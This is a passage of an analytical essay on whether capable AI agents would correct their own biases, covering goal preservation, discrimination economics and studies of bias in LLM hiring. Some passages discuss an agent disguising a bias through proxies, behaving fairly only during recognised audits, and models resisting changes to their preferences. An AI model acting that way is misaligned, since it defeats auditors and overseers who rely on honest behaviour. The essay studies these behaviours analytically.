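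Whether an AI would refrain from improving itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and ensuring that an improved version keeps its goals. Salib thinks recognising the risk is easiest, since most people can understand it, and keeping the goals fixed is hardest. He therefore predicts that AI systems with roughly human abilities would stop improving themselves until they could keep their goals fixed, although people might go on improving them anyway.

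#### Small corrections

Salib's argument is mainly about large gains in capability. Whether it applies to a small correction depends on how the agent makes the correction. If the optimistic gambler discovered its bias, it could write itself a note to subtract 0.15 from every estimate. This wouldn't change its goal or create a rival. If the note had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a loss of 100,000, R would be only 10.

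The gambler could instead retrain itself on thousands of past gambles. That might remove the same bias, but it would also change parameters that affect other things, possibly including its goal. If the chance of the same loss were 2%, R would be 2,000. An agent that takes Salib's argument seriously should therefore still correct many biases, but prefer notes, better data and outside checks to retraining, so a bias that only retraining could remove would be more likely to last.

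Salib describes moving an AI to faster hardware, without any new training, as a "relatively limited and low-risk" improvement. He adds that even this could eventually change the AI's priorities, since a mind running at enormous speed would face a very different world. Making exact copies also avoids retraining, but the copies may compete if each one's goals refer to itself, and large groups can behave in ways that no member intended.

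#### Replies to Salib

Some agents have goals that don't refer to themselves. If an AI wants there to be more paperclips, whoever makes them, an improved copy with the same goal would help achieve it. Salib accepts this but expects self-centred goals to be the default, because training usually has to reward a system for what it does itself. That is plausible for a system trained from scratch on a single task, but less clear for one that also learns from human writing, which contains many goals that anyone could help achieve.

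An agent may have reason to improve itself even at a high risk of changing its goal. Suppose it has a 5% chance of achieving its goal as it is, and an improved version that kept the goal would have a 50% chance. If a version with a different goal would be no help at all, the agent should go ahead as long as the chance of keeping the goal is above 10%. Salib's argument is therefore strongest for agents that are already doing well. Agents also have reason to be cautious about removing minor biases, since an agent that would succeed anyway has little to gain by removing them.

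Competition could also push an agent to change itself, since other systems that are improving may overtake it if it stays as it is. Salib replies that AI systems might cooperate more easily than people do, either because they can show each other their code or because only a few of them can improve themselves. But he concedes that reading another system's code may be as hard as interpreting its goals.

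Salib also concedes that an AI that knew how to preserve its goals could improve itself without this risk. It might require a mathematical proof before making any change, as the Gödel machine, a theoretical design, does. But a problem arises if the agent acts only when its system of logic proves an action safe, and its successor will use the same logic to make decisions the agent can't foresee. To approve the successor in general, the agent has to prove that whatever this logic proves safe really is safe. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent logic of this kind can prove that only for actions it can already prove safe directly. The agent could give its successor a weaker logic that it can prove reliable, but then each generation's logic would be weaker than the last. The agent would face the same problem in proving that its unchanged future self is trustworthy, so this isn't a special reason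 to keep a bias. In practice, an agent would probably have to rely on tests and probabilities, and accept some risk whether or not it changes itself.

### Whether an agent has reason to protect its goal

Salib assumes that an agent has reason to prevent a later version of itself from pursuing different goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to prevent this. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments rely only on means-rationality.

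In one example from Southan and colleagues, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons the goal on Monday night and declines a friend's cake on Tuesday. On Monday there was no cake to eat, and by Tuesday she no longer had the goal. Southan and colleagues conclude that she was never instrumentally irrational, because she never failed to take the means to her goal while she had it.

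A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* adapts another of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, but she will lose this goal after the first day unless she presses a button. The critic argues that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall then and keeping the goal is necessary to get one. Southan answered a similar objection about Ronya by saying that she "fails by 'the goal' but never fails by 'her goal.'"

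The critic is right about agents like Everitt and colleagues' realistic ones, which count an unfinished wall as a loss now even if nobody will mind it later. But an agent can have a goal in a looser sense, and wanting a blue wall doesn't by itself settle how the agent should regard a future in which it no longer wants one. Southan claims only that abandoning a goal needn't be instrumentally irrational, and finds it plausible that AI systems will protect their goals for other reasons.

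If Southan and colleagues are right, an agent need not count damage to its goal as a loss, so it may have less reason to avoid a risky correction. Salib's case for caution would weaken too. The agent would still have a reason to correct a bias that makes it less successful while it has the goal. But it could also get rid of the error by abandoning the goal. If the coin pessimist stopped wanting money, it would no longer be making a goal-relative error, and means-rationality alone would not rule out this change of goal.

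### Whether self-improvement is a general tendency

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds some support for goal preservation, but not for Bostrom's claim that most intelligent agents would seek to improve their own thinking. Gallow points out that something can be valuable to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would be useful for many purposes, but trying to become one takes time and will probably fail. Similarly, a superintelligence that only wanted to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible should not improve its mind first, because that would delay the delivery.

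To test Bostrom's claim, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are random. Every complete way the world could go, including everything Sia does, gets a random value. Given any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, so she is as likely to prefer leaving her mind alone as improving it.

With three or more options, random desires slightly favour acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act has a certain result, and two other acts each have two equally likely results. If the values of all five results come from the same bell curve, Sia will choose the certain act about 37% of the time and each of the others about 32% of the time. The value of an uncertain act is the average of its two possible results, so it is extreme less often. The certain act is therefore more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst.

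Gallow suspects that cognitive enhancement leaves more to chance, because Sia can't know what she will choose once she thinks differently. Keeping her desires, by contrast, often has an advantage. Suppose she will later choose between A and B, and changing her desires would make her choose A. If she keeps them, she can have whichever she prefers. The three possible outcomes are A with her old desires, B with her old desires, and A with new ones. If each is equally likely to be the one she now values most, she will keep her desires two-thirds of the time. By the same reasoning, she will tend to prefer acts that leave her more choices later.

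These results weaken any general prediction that capable agents will correct their biases, but they matter less when we know something about the agent. If Sia's desires are random, she is as likely to dislike improving her mind, in itself, as to like it. Good's theorem excludes such preferences by assuming that gaining information has no downside of its own. Gallow includes them because real agents may care about how things happen as well as how they turn out. However, Gallow agrees it is a fair concern that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to have any random desire.

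A narrow correction may also leave little to chance. If the optimistic gambler subtracts 0.15 from its estimates, it can predict that it will decline the gambles it now rates between 0.5 and 0.65 and treat all the others as before. It could predict much less if it redesigned its whole way of thinking. Gallow's doubt about cognitive enhancement, like Salib's argument, therefore applies more to sweeping changes than to small ones.

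Other critics question the step from a goal to the means. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. The decision rule used here assumes that an act promotes a goal if it raises expected utility. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that something can serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole. For example, an assistant might want both to give accurate answers and to obey an instruction not to alter its own settings. Removing a bias from its settings would serve accuracy but break the instruction. If the assistant knew about the bias, it could instead correct for it in each answer.

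## Judging whether a social bias is an error for the system

A social bias means treating people differently by group in a way that others judge unfair. Whether an agent has reason to correct one depends on its cause. Suppose a company's AI agent fills each job by choosing between an applicant from group A and one from group B. For one job, it hires an A applicant who will produce 100 units of output over a B applicant who would have produced 104. It may have done so because it has a false belief about group B, relies on predictions that are accurate on average but wrong in this case, pursues a biased measure of success, or prefers not to hire people from group B.

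Economists have studied the same possibilities in human employers. They usually separate taste-based discrimination, in which an employer's own preferences count against a group, from statistical discrimination, in which an employer uses group membership to predict something about an individual. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, point out that these predictions can be wrong. The accuracy of its beliefs matters a great deal for an agent that might correct itself. Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 empirical papers on discrimination from ten economics journals. Of these, 49 tested whether the cause was taste or prediction, but only 7 tested whether the underlying beliefs were accurate.

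### A false belief

Suppose the agent's goal is to maximise output, and it underestimates the output of applicants from group B by 10 units. It must choose between an applicant from group A who would produce 100 units and one from group B who would produce 104. It estimates the B applicant's output at 94, so it hires the A applicant and loses 4 units. The bias is an error relative to the agent's goal, so the agent has an instrumental reason to correct it.

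The false belief changes a decision only when the B applicant is better by less than 10 units. If the B applicant's lead is equally likely to be anywhere from −20 to 20, that happens in a quarter of decisions, and the average loss in those decisions is 5 units. The agent therefore loses an average of 1.25 units per job, or 1,250 over 1,000 jobs.

The agent can discover its error only if it sometimes hires from group B, just as an agent can't learn from gambles it declines. It hires from B in another quarter of decisions, when the B applicant is better by more than 10. Bohren and colleagues cite theoretical work in which even employers who learn perfectly from evidence can keep a false belief, because hiring someone to learn about their group can mean passing over the applicant who seems best now.

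An agent can make this mistake without starting from a stereotype. It might have the true average for everyone in group B but no data showing that the group's more able members are the ones who apply.

### An accurate prediction

Statistical discrimination can also be accurate. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, describe a model that Edmund Phelps proposed in 1972. An employer sees each applicant's score on an imperfect test and knows the average output of each group. The best estimate of an applicant's output is

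w × test score + (1 − w) × group average

where w is the same ratio of variances as in the correction for the optimiser's curse, so it is smaller when the test is less reliable.

Suppose group A really does average 100 and group B 90, perhaps because B's members went to worse schools, and w is 0.5. An A applicant who scores 102 gets an estimate of 0.5 × 102 + 0.5 × 100 = 101. A B applicant who scores 108 gets 0.5 × 108 + 0.5 × 90 = 99. An agent that ignored groups would hire the B applicant, who scored higher, and get 99 units on average. If it used group membership, it would hire the A applicant instead and get 2 more units on average.

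If the bias adds 2 units to a typical hire's output, an agent that cares only about output has reason to keep it. Some B applicants still lose jobs they would have done better than the person hired, and this applicant may be one of those who would have produced 104 units. But the agent can't identify them from the information it has.

Better information about individuals would weaken the agent's reason to use group membership. If a more precise test raised w to 0.9, the same scores would give estimates of 101.8 for the A applicant and 106.2 for the B applicant, so the agent would hire the B applicant. A more capable agent may therefore rely less on group averages if it can learn more about each person, but extra computing power alone might only help it use those averages more precisely.

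In another version of Phelps's model, both groups have the same average but the test is less reliable for group B. Suppose both average 100, and w is 0.8 for group A and 0.5 for group B. An applicant who scores 120 gets an estimate of 116 in group A and 110 in group B. Low scorers in group B benefit, since a score of 80 gets an estimate of 90, compared with 84 in group A. But an employer with many applicants for each job hires only from the top, so group A gets most of the jobs. An agent in this position has reason to look for a better test for group B, because it is missing some of the best applicants.

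#### Predictions that make themselves true

Kenneth Arrow showed in 1973 that employers' belief about a group can be accurate partly because employers act on it. Suppose a skilled worker is worth 50 to an employer, and testing whether an applicant is skilled costs 15. An employer that thinks 20% of group B are skilled expects 0.2 × 50 − 15 = −5 from testing a B applicant, so it doesn't test them. Members of group B then gain nothing by acquiring skills, so few do, and the belief stays accurate. If employers thought 60% were skilled, they would expect 0.6 × 50 − 15 = 15 from each test, so they would test B applicants, and more of group B would have a reason to train.

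In this case, more data would only confirm the agent's belief. An agent that fills a few jobs can't do much to change this, but one that screens applicants for a large part of the job market could. If its goal covered output over many years, it would have reason to start testing B applicants and tell them that training would pay. Fang and Moro note that a temporary hiring quota might have the same effect, although in most models inequality can persist even when employers meet the quota.

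#### Fairness goals and penalties

An agent that values fairness as well as output may give up the 2 units. If its utility falls by 3 whenever someone misses out on a job because of group membership, using group membership leaves the agent 1 unit worse off overall, so the bias is an error by the agent's own standard.

Such an agent still has to know what counts as fair. Waters and Honenberger mention a mathematical result that, in many cases, no agent can satisfy every standard of equal treatment at once. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply, and 50 of the A applicants and 20 of the B applicants are qualified. An agent that interviews exactly the qualified people makes no mistakes about either group, but it interviews 50% of A and 20% of B. If it interviews 35 people from each group, it has to turn away at least 15 qualified A applicants and interview at least 15 unqualified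 B applicants. An agent that corrects its behaviour to meet one of these standards could still look biased by the other.

Penalties work differently because they depend on somebody detecting the bias. Suppose the agent loses 500 units if an auditor catches a biased hire, and the chance of that is 1%. The expected penalty of 5 units is greater than the 2 units gained from the bias, so the agent would do better to stop using group membership. But suppose it could use applicants' former colleges as a rough substitute for group membership. This might keep 1.5 of the 2 units and reduce the chance of detection to 0.1%, which makes the expected penalty 0.5. The agent would then gain 1 unit per hire if it disguised the bias, compared with nothing if it stopped being biased.

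An auditor who checked only whether changing the applicant's name changed the decision would conclude that the penalty had worked. An agent that could recognise audits might also treat the groups equally only during them. Penalties are more likely to remove a bias based on a false belief, because dropping the bias then increases the agent's output as well as avoiding the penalty.

### A biased target

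Suppose instead that the agent predicts the ratings that managers will give to new employees, and managers rate people from group B 10 points below their actual output. The B applicant who would produce 104 would get a rating of 94, and the A applicant who would produce 100 would get a rating of 100. If the agent's goal is high ratings, it is right to hire the A applicant. If its goal is output, it loses 4 units by hiring the A applicant, just as it would with a false belief.

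Greater capability could therefore have opposite effects, depending on the agent's goal. An agent that wants high ratings will reproduce the managers' bias more faithfully as it gets better at predicting them. An agent that wants output has reason to compare the ratings with independent evidence, such as sales figures, and correct for the difference. If it has only the ratings, it may never suspect that they are biased.

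Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord (2024), in *The Technology of Outrage*, describe the same difficulty for machine learning in general. If all the available data reflect social bias, the most accurate model may reproduce it, and a fairer model may be less accurate because no data exist on the world as people would like it to be. They add that adjusting the data can create new problems. For example, developers might correct a shortage of low-income households in the data by adding many from a single region, and the model would then make poor predictions about low-income households elsewhere.

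A company usually wants output and collects ratings because they are easier to measure. But neither the company's intention nor training on ratings determines the agent's goal, as shown by the agent that collected more keys than it needed.

### A preference

Gary Becker's 1957 book *The Economics of Discrimination* describes employers who dislike hiring from a group. The lecture notes *Discrimination* (Williams 2015) give a standard version of Becker's model, in which an employer's utility is its profit minus an amount d for each B worker it hires. Suppose the agent's utility is the output of the people it hires, minus 5 for each B hire. If the B applicant would produce 104 units and the A applicant 100, the agent values the B applicant at 104 − 5 = 99 and hires the A applicant. Compared with hiring the B applicant, this lowers output by 4 but raises the agent's utility by 1.

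This agent has no instrumental reason to remove the preference, because it would then hire the B applicant, and hiring that applicant scores 99 instead of 100 on its current utility function. Only a hedonistic agent like the one described earlier would accept the change.

Other incentives can still change what the agent does. In Becker's model, an employer hires from group B if those workers accept wages at least d lower than everyone else's. An expected penalty of 5 for rejecting the B applicant would also lead the agent here to choose that applicant, because it prefers the A applicant by only 1. In both cases the preference remains, and the agent would act on it again if the incentive disappeared.

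### Whether competition would remove the bias

Becker's model implies that prejudice costs the employer money too. Suppose prejudice elsewhere has pushed group B's wages 3 below group A's. An employer with a d of 5 still won't hire from B, so it pays 3 more per worker than an unprejudiced rival for the same output. The rival can expand by taking market share from it. As more unprejudiced employers hire from group B, the wage gap closes and prejudiced firms lose money or leave the market. Arrow objected that the model therefore "predicts the absence of the phenomenon it was designed to explain".

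Later economists offered reasons why discrimination might last anyway. Williams describes a model in which owners enjoy hiring from group A and accept lower profits in return, so they don't sell to someone who would run the firm more profitably. In another model, looking for work takes time and effort, and B workers accept lower wages because some employers will reject them. Even unprejudiced employers can then pay them less. A US Bureau of Labor Statistics review (BLS 1999) notes that prejudiced employers can survive indefinitely where competition is weak. According to the encyclopedia entry *Discrimination, Taste For*, competition also does little about prejudiced customers, who can keep paying for what they want.

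Some evidence supports Becker's prediction. *Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?* (Pager, 2016) followed up an experiment in which matched teams of applicants applied for jobs. Pacific Standard's *Racist Hiring Practices Hurt Employers Too* reports that the teams applied to 170 firms, nearly a quarter of which discriminated against Black applicants. Six years later, 36% of the firms that discriminated had failed, compared with 17% of the others. Only about 40 firms discriminated, however, and Pager acknowledged that employers who discriminate may also make other bad decisions. The American Conservative's *Do Businesses Pay a Price for Racial Discrimination?* reports that the difference remained after she controlled for factors such as the firms' size and industry.

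Competition of this kind drives prejudiced firms out of the market without changing their preferences. Similarly, customers could switch from a biased AI hiring agent to a better one, or the supplier could retrain the agent to avoid losing customers. Either response would reduce bias in the market without the agent correcting itself.

This pressure may also be weak. A company learns how its recruits perform only after months of work, and never learns how rejected applicants would have performed. If it judges recruits by biased ratings, it won't see the loss from biased hiring. Customers also need a less biased product to switch to. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that whenever the language models they tested showed a racial or gender bias in hiring, it favoured the same groups. If all the leading products share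 a bias, none of them loses customers to the others because of it.

Scale could strengthen the pressure to correct biases. Karvonen and Marks note that platforms such as LinkedIn and Indeed process hundreds of millions of candidate profiles, so a supplier could measure a loss of 1.25 units per job far more easily than a single employer. But the supplier would correct only the biases that make its product worse for customers. If group membership helps predict output, competition rewards the supplier that uses it, unless the law forbids this or customers object.

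### Telling the sources apart

As with the coin pessimist and the indebted agent, a record of decisions rarely shows whether a bias comes from false beliefs or from preferences. Suppose an employer hires applicants whose estimates are at least 100, and each estimate gives equal weight to the applicant's test score and their group's average. Both groups actually average 100. An employer who wrongly thinks group B averages 90 will require a score of 110 from B applicants, because 0.5 × 110 + 0.5 × 90 = 100. An employer with accurate beliefs, but whose distaste for group B raises the estimate they require from B applicants to 105, will also require a score of 110, because 0.5 × 110 + 0.5 × 100 = 105. Bohren and colleagues call a set of combinations of beliefs and preferences that produce the same behaviour an isodiscrimination curve.

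A more precise test distinguishes these two employers. With a weight of 0.9 on the score, the employer with the false belief requires a score of 101.1 from B applicants, while the employer with the distaste still requires 105.6. Accurate information about the groups also distinguishes them, because it should correct the false belief but leave the distaste unchanged. The table shows how these two changes would affect the hiring agent.

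| Source of the bias | Accurate figures for each group's output | A more precise test of each applicant |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | Bias ends | Bias shrinks |
| Accurate prediction | No change | Bias shrinks |
| Biased ratings, if ratings are the goal | No change | Bias remains |
| Preference | No change | Bias remains |

Replacing the managers' ratings with unbiased ones would distinguish the last two, since only the agent that wants high ratings would then change its decisions.

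Bohren and colleagues tried this approach on people. Some participants, acting as workers, answered a set of questions. Others, acting as employers, saw 20 worker profiles with details such as country, gender, age and favourite films, and stated the highest wage they would pay each worker. Employers earned more if the worker they hired had answered more questions correctly. They offered less to Americans than to Indians, and less to women than to men.

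Americans had scored slightly higher than Indians, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Women had scored lower than men, by much more than the difference in wage offers. If the employers had known this, their offers would have implied a dislike of Americans and of men. But when asked to predict the scores, employers thought Americans had done much worse than Indians and women only slightly worse than men. False beliefs therefore explained most of the apparent preference. After seeing the true averages, employers made offers to ten more workers, and these offers moved significantly in the direction those averages implied.

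The same tests are easier to run on an AI agent, because researchers can give identical copies different information and compare their decisions.

### Asking language models not to discriminate

Studies of language models in hiring often give the model identical applications under different names, a method economists use to test human employers. In 2023, Tamkin et al. and Veldanda et al. found that telling a model not to discriminate removed most racial and gender bias. In one instruction, the user says it is really important to them that characteristics like race and gender do not influence the decision.

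Karvonen and Marks tested whether this still works in more realistic conditions. They used 116 short scenarios from the earlier work and 111 real résumés from people in information technology, and changed the details that signalled race or gender. They asked the models whether each candidate should get an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed account of fair hiring. The main results are averages across all four.

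In the simple version of the task, the instructions worked, and four openly available models showed racial differences of less than 2 percentage points. The researchers then added a real company's name and location, and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the difference for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed differences of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The difference reached 15 points for some combinations of model, context and instruction.

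The biases always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The models also favoured candidates in alumni groups at two historically Black colleges, Howard University and Morehouse College, over those in alumni groups at Georgetown or Emory. These colleges differ in other ways, such as prestige, but removing names from applications may not be enough to remove this kind of bias.

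Karvonen and Marks cite a large 2025 study by An and colleagues that included job descriptions and locations and found smaller racial and gender biases, of 1 to 2%. Karvonen and Marks's own scenarios usually lacked a detailed job description. They tested models from 2025 or earlier, so their figures don't establish how current models behave.

#### Which source the results fit

These results don't show which of the four sources is responsible. A model might wrongly believe that Black candidates perform better than white candidates with the same résumé. It might correctly infer that someone who built the same record despite discrimination is more able. It might have learned to predict decisions that people approved of during training, or it might prefer to interview Black candidates. Distinguishing these explanations would require data on how well the candidates did the job, which name-swapping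 studies don't collect.

Karvonen and Marks tested whether the bias came from phrases in Meta's description about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which a model might have treated as a request to favour some groups. When they removed these phrases, the bias remained about the same size.

A small, constant preference could produce a bias that comes and goes, because it changes a decision only when a candidate is close to the cut-off. Adding company details or applying a stricter standard could bring more candidates close to the cut-off.

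The bias conflicts with the instruction, whatever its source. If a model's goal is to do what the user asks, the bias is an error by that standard, and correcting it would have served that goal. The models may not have corrected it because they were unable to detect it.

#### Whether reasoning helps

Asking the models to explain their reasoning before answering seemed to help at first. With Meta's details, the racial difference in the three commercial models disappeared. It came back when the researchers also told the models to accept only candidates in the top 10%. (They used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for this condition, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone.)

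Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender. They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, using the extended reasoning it had learned through reinforcement learning, in a condition where it interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Changing the candidate's race or gender reversed the decision for 63 résumés, and in every case the model gave reasons unrelated to either.

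The models weren't necessarily hiding anything, because a model that sees one candidate at a time has no pattern to notice. An agent could find the pattern by testing itself. Suppose it reassessed 100 résumés with the names changed, and 12 decisions changed in favour of Black candidates and 2 in favour of white candidates. If the names made no difference, the gap between the two numbers would typically be about √14 ≈ 3.7. A gap of 10 is 2.7 times as large, which is good evidence of bias.

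An instruction to be fair may fail because the model has to judge its own fairness one decision at a time. An instruction to compare its decisions on matched résumés and correct any consistent difference would give the model something it could check. An agent that processes many applications and keeps records could follow this second instruction more easily than a model that answers a single question.

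#### Changing the model from outside

Karvonen and Marks had more success by editing the models' internal calculations. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations. For race and for gender, the researchers compared the average activations for the two groups, which gave them a direction along which the groups differed. If u is a direction of length 1 and b is the midpoint between the two groups along it, the edit replaces each activation v with

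v − (v·u − b)u

where v·u measures how far v lies along the direction. Suppose one group averages 3 along this direction and the other averages −1. The midpoint is 1, so the edit sets every candidate to 1 and leaves the rest of the activation alone.

This edit usually reduced the differences in interview rates to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5. The researchers found the directions using the simple scenarios, but the edit also worked on real résumés and on the bias from college membership. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, two models lost less than half a point, Gemma-3 27B lost 1.1 points, and Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7. A cruder version, which set the direction to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

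The edit would block the bias whether it came from a false belief about race, an accurate prediction or a preference, so its success doesn't show which of these is the source either. The cruder version caused damage, and the risk of similar damage might deter an agent from making such a change to itself.

### How models value different groups

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure what models value more generally. They gave 23 models pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models had to say which they preferred, answering only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question in both orders and used the proportion of each answer to estimate a utility for every outcome. In their model, each outcome x has an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², and the chance of preferring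 x to y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. If the averages are equal, the chance is 50%.

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more consistent preferences, with the largest giving circular answers less than 1% of the time. Omohundro's argument predicts that circular preferences will fade in more capable agents, although this experiment can't show that the models removed them deliberately. More consistent models still didn't value people equally. The researchers estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued Chinese lives above American ones, Pakistani lives above Chinese ones, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If asked directly, however, it might deny valuing one country's people above another's.

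#### Problems with the exchange rates

The figure of ten lives to one comes from fitting a curve for each country in which the utility of N lives is a × ln(N) + b. The parameter a measures how much the number of lives matters, and b measures how much the model values that country's people. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a), so a rate of ten to one requires a difference in b of about 2.3 × a.

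A large exchange rate can reflect a strong preference between countries or a weak response to the number of lives. Suppose the exchange rate is ten to one and every outcome has a variance of 1. If a is 1, the difference in b is 2.3, and the model prefers one Japanese life to one American life about 95% of the time. If a is 0.1, the difference is 0.23, and that falls to about 56%. In the second case, the model would also prefer saving ten people from one country to saving one person from that country only about 56% of the time, so it barely responds to the number of lives.

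The forced choice also prevents a model from answering that the lives are equally valuable. An indifferent model could still show this by choosing each option half the time, and asking in both orders cancels out any tendency to pick the first option. But a slight, consistent lean towards one country would count as a preference even if the model would have called the options equal when allowed to.

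The choices also may not predict what a model would do. When Mazeika and colleagues let models answer in their own words, for example about which painting to save from a fire, the largest picked the option with the highest estimated utility just over 60% of the time. That is far better than chance when there are many options, but other factors could still have a large influence on a real decision.

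#### Whether the valuations are errors

The valuations appear to be preferences, like the hiring agent's distaste of 5. If they are, GPT-4o would have no instrumental reason to change them. But a model might also treat the options as evidence about something else, such as how much help people in each country already get, and its choices would then depend on beliefs that could be wrong. Or it may have learned to imitate patterns in text or in people's approval without valuing the outcomes.

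The model's denial may reflect a goal of treating nationalities equally. If so, the unequal valuations are errors by its own standard, and it would have reason to correct them once it saw them. But it may have only learned to say that it values everyone equally, in which case it would have no such reason. Showing the model a record of its choices and then asking new questions in a different form would test this better than asking what it values.

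Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models were more opposed to future changes in their preferences. The researchers described futures in which a model's ranking of two outcomes had reversed, and larger models tended to rate these futures lower when the original preference was stronger. We would expect this if the preferences worked like goals, though the researchers say it doesn't show that present models actively resist such changes.

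They then tried changing a model's preferences to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly, whose members they based on US census data. This reduced the model's political bias, including in situations the training didn't cover. The researchers chose the new standard and made the change themselves, so the experiment shows that developers can alter such preferences, not that a model would change them for its own reasons.

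## Testing the prediction on current AI systems

If the argument is right, an agent should remove or offset a bias whenever it expects to gain more than it gives up by doing so. This applies only to agents that have a goal, can change their own reasoning, and have good evidence that the bias makes them less successful. An agent that met these conditions and repeatedly left the bias alone would be evidence against the prediction. So would an agent that corrected harmless biases as readily as damaging ones, because its goal would not explain its choices. A bias that persists in a system that cannot change its own reasoning is not evidence either way.

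Bias can also shrink for reasons unrelated to the prediction. Suppose the optimistic gambler, which overstates its chances by 0.15, is a language model. Its developers might retrain it on past gambles until its estimates are accurate. The model might notice that one gamble looks too good and lower its estimate for that gamble alone. Or it might study its record, conclude that it is too optimistic, and save an instruction to subtract 0.15 from every future estimate. Only the last case tests the prediction directly, because the model has chosen to change itself.

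Most of the evidence concerns developers retraining models or models reasoning within a single task. It can still show how hard a bias is to correct and whether a model can recognise it. Comparisons between more and less capable models are also relevant to the convergent rationality thesis, although they can't show why a bias declined.

### Reasoning biases in larger models

*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 language models for eight biases known from human psychology. One was framing, in which the wording of a choice affects the answer. For example, a surgeon with an 83% success rate may sound better than one with an 11% mortality rate, although 89% of the second surgeon's patients survive. The researchers wrote 220 scenarios, filled in each with 25 sets of details, presented every version with five levels of background information, and collected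 about 2.9 million answers.

The share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for the smallest model in the Qwen2.5 family. Larger models usually did better, but the gains shrank above about 32 billion parameters. The table gives the share of biased answers for four Qwen2.5 models and for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the same developer. Reasoning models are trained to write out many intermediate steps before they answer.

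| Model | All eight biases | Anchoring | Framing | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 57% | 44% | 70% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 39% | 42% | 64% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 31% | 28% | 40% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 31% | 24% | 44% | 60% |
| QwQ, 32 billion | 20% | 22% | 18% | 41% |

The last column measures how far a model judges likelihood by resemblance to a stereotype, and larger models were no less biased on it. But probably not all of the answers counted as biased are mistakes. In one example, a therapist and an electrician are standing together, one in smart clothes and the other in overalls, and the model has to say which is the therapist. Knipper and colleagues count "either" as the unbiased answer, but clothes are some evidence of a person's job, so the person in smart clothes is a better guess. In another test, preferring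 a certain 100 coins to a gamble worth 150 on average counts as biased, though it may only reflect a preference for avoiding risk.

The scoring may also overstate weak models' resistance to bias, because it counts an irrelevant answer as not biased even when the model misunderstood the question. If small models misunderstand more often than large ones, the benefit of size is greater than the table suggests.

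Knipper and colleagues conclude that reasoning models improved clearly only on framing. Their scores are a little more favourable to reasoning models, since QwQ-32B did better than the Qwen2.5 model of the same size on all eight biases. But the two models differ in more than their use of reasoning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

More detailed prompts, some of which asked for objective and accurate answers, reduced most biases. The share of answers that gave too much weight to a vivid example fell from 28% with the briefest prompts to 13% with the most detailed. But the share that blamed people's character for behaviour that could have had other causes rose from 33% to 46%. Extra information can draw a model's attention to the wrong details. When a model reasons more carefully because a user asked it to, it is working around a bias for one task.

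### Whether longer reasoning removes bias

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) varied the amount of reasoning more directly. It tested seven models from four families: Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each with reasoning on and off, and separate reasoning and non-reasoning models from DeepSeek and Qwen. The models answered 30 management questions, five for each of six biases. Each question came in two versions that differed only in an irrelevant detail, such as a number that might act as an anchor.

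The bias score is the change in the average answer divided by the range of the answer scale, and it is positive if people's answers tend to move in the same direction. For example, if an irrelevant number raised the average answer from 4 to 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 11, and such numbers tend to raise people's answers too, the score would be 1.6/10 = 0.16. Kraishan found that anchoring affected every model, with an average score close to this.

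Reasoning models were not less biased in any of the four families. Their absolute bias scores were 0.031 higher on average, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.010 to 0.074, so there may be no difference. Framing moved the models in the opposite direction from people, with an average score of −0.336. A model that overcorrects is still sensitive to irrelevant wording, but a test for only the human pattern would have missed this.

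The study can't rule out benefits from much longer reasoning. Kraishan allowed the models up to 8,192 tokens, but Claude used an average of 620 at that setting and GPT-5.1 used about 118. With only five questions per bias, the study could also have missed moderate effects. Asking the models to restate every number before answering reduced anchoring on all five questions, but only by 0.015 on average, about a tenth of the original effect.

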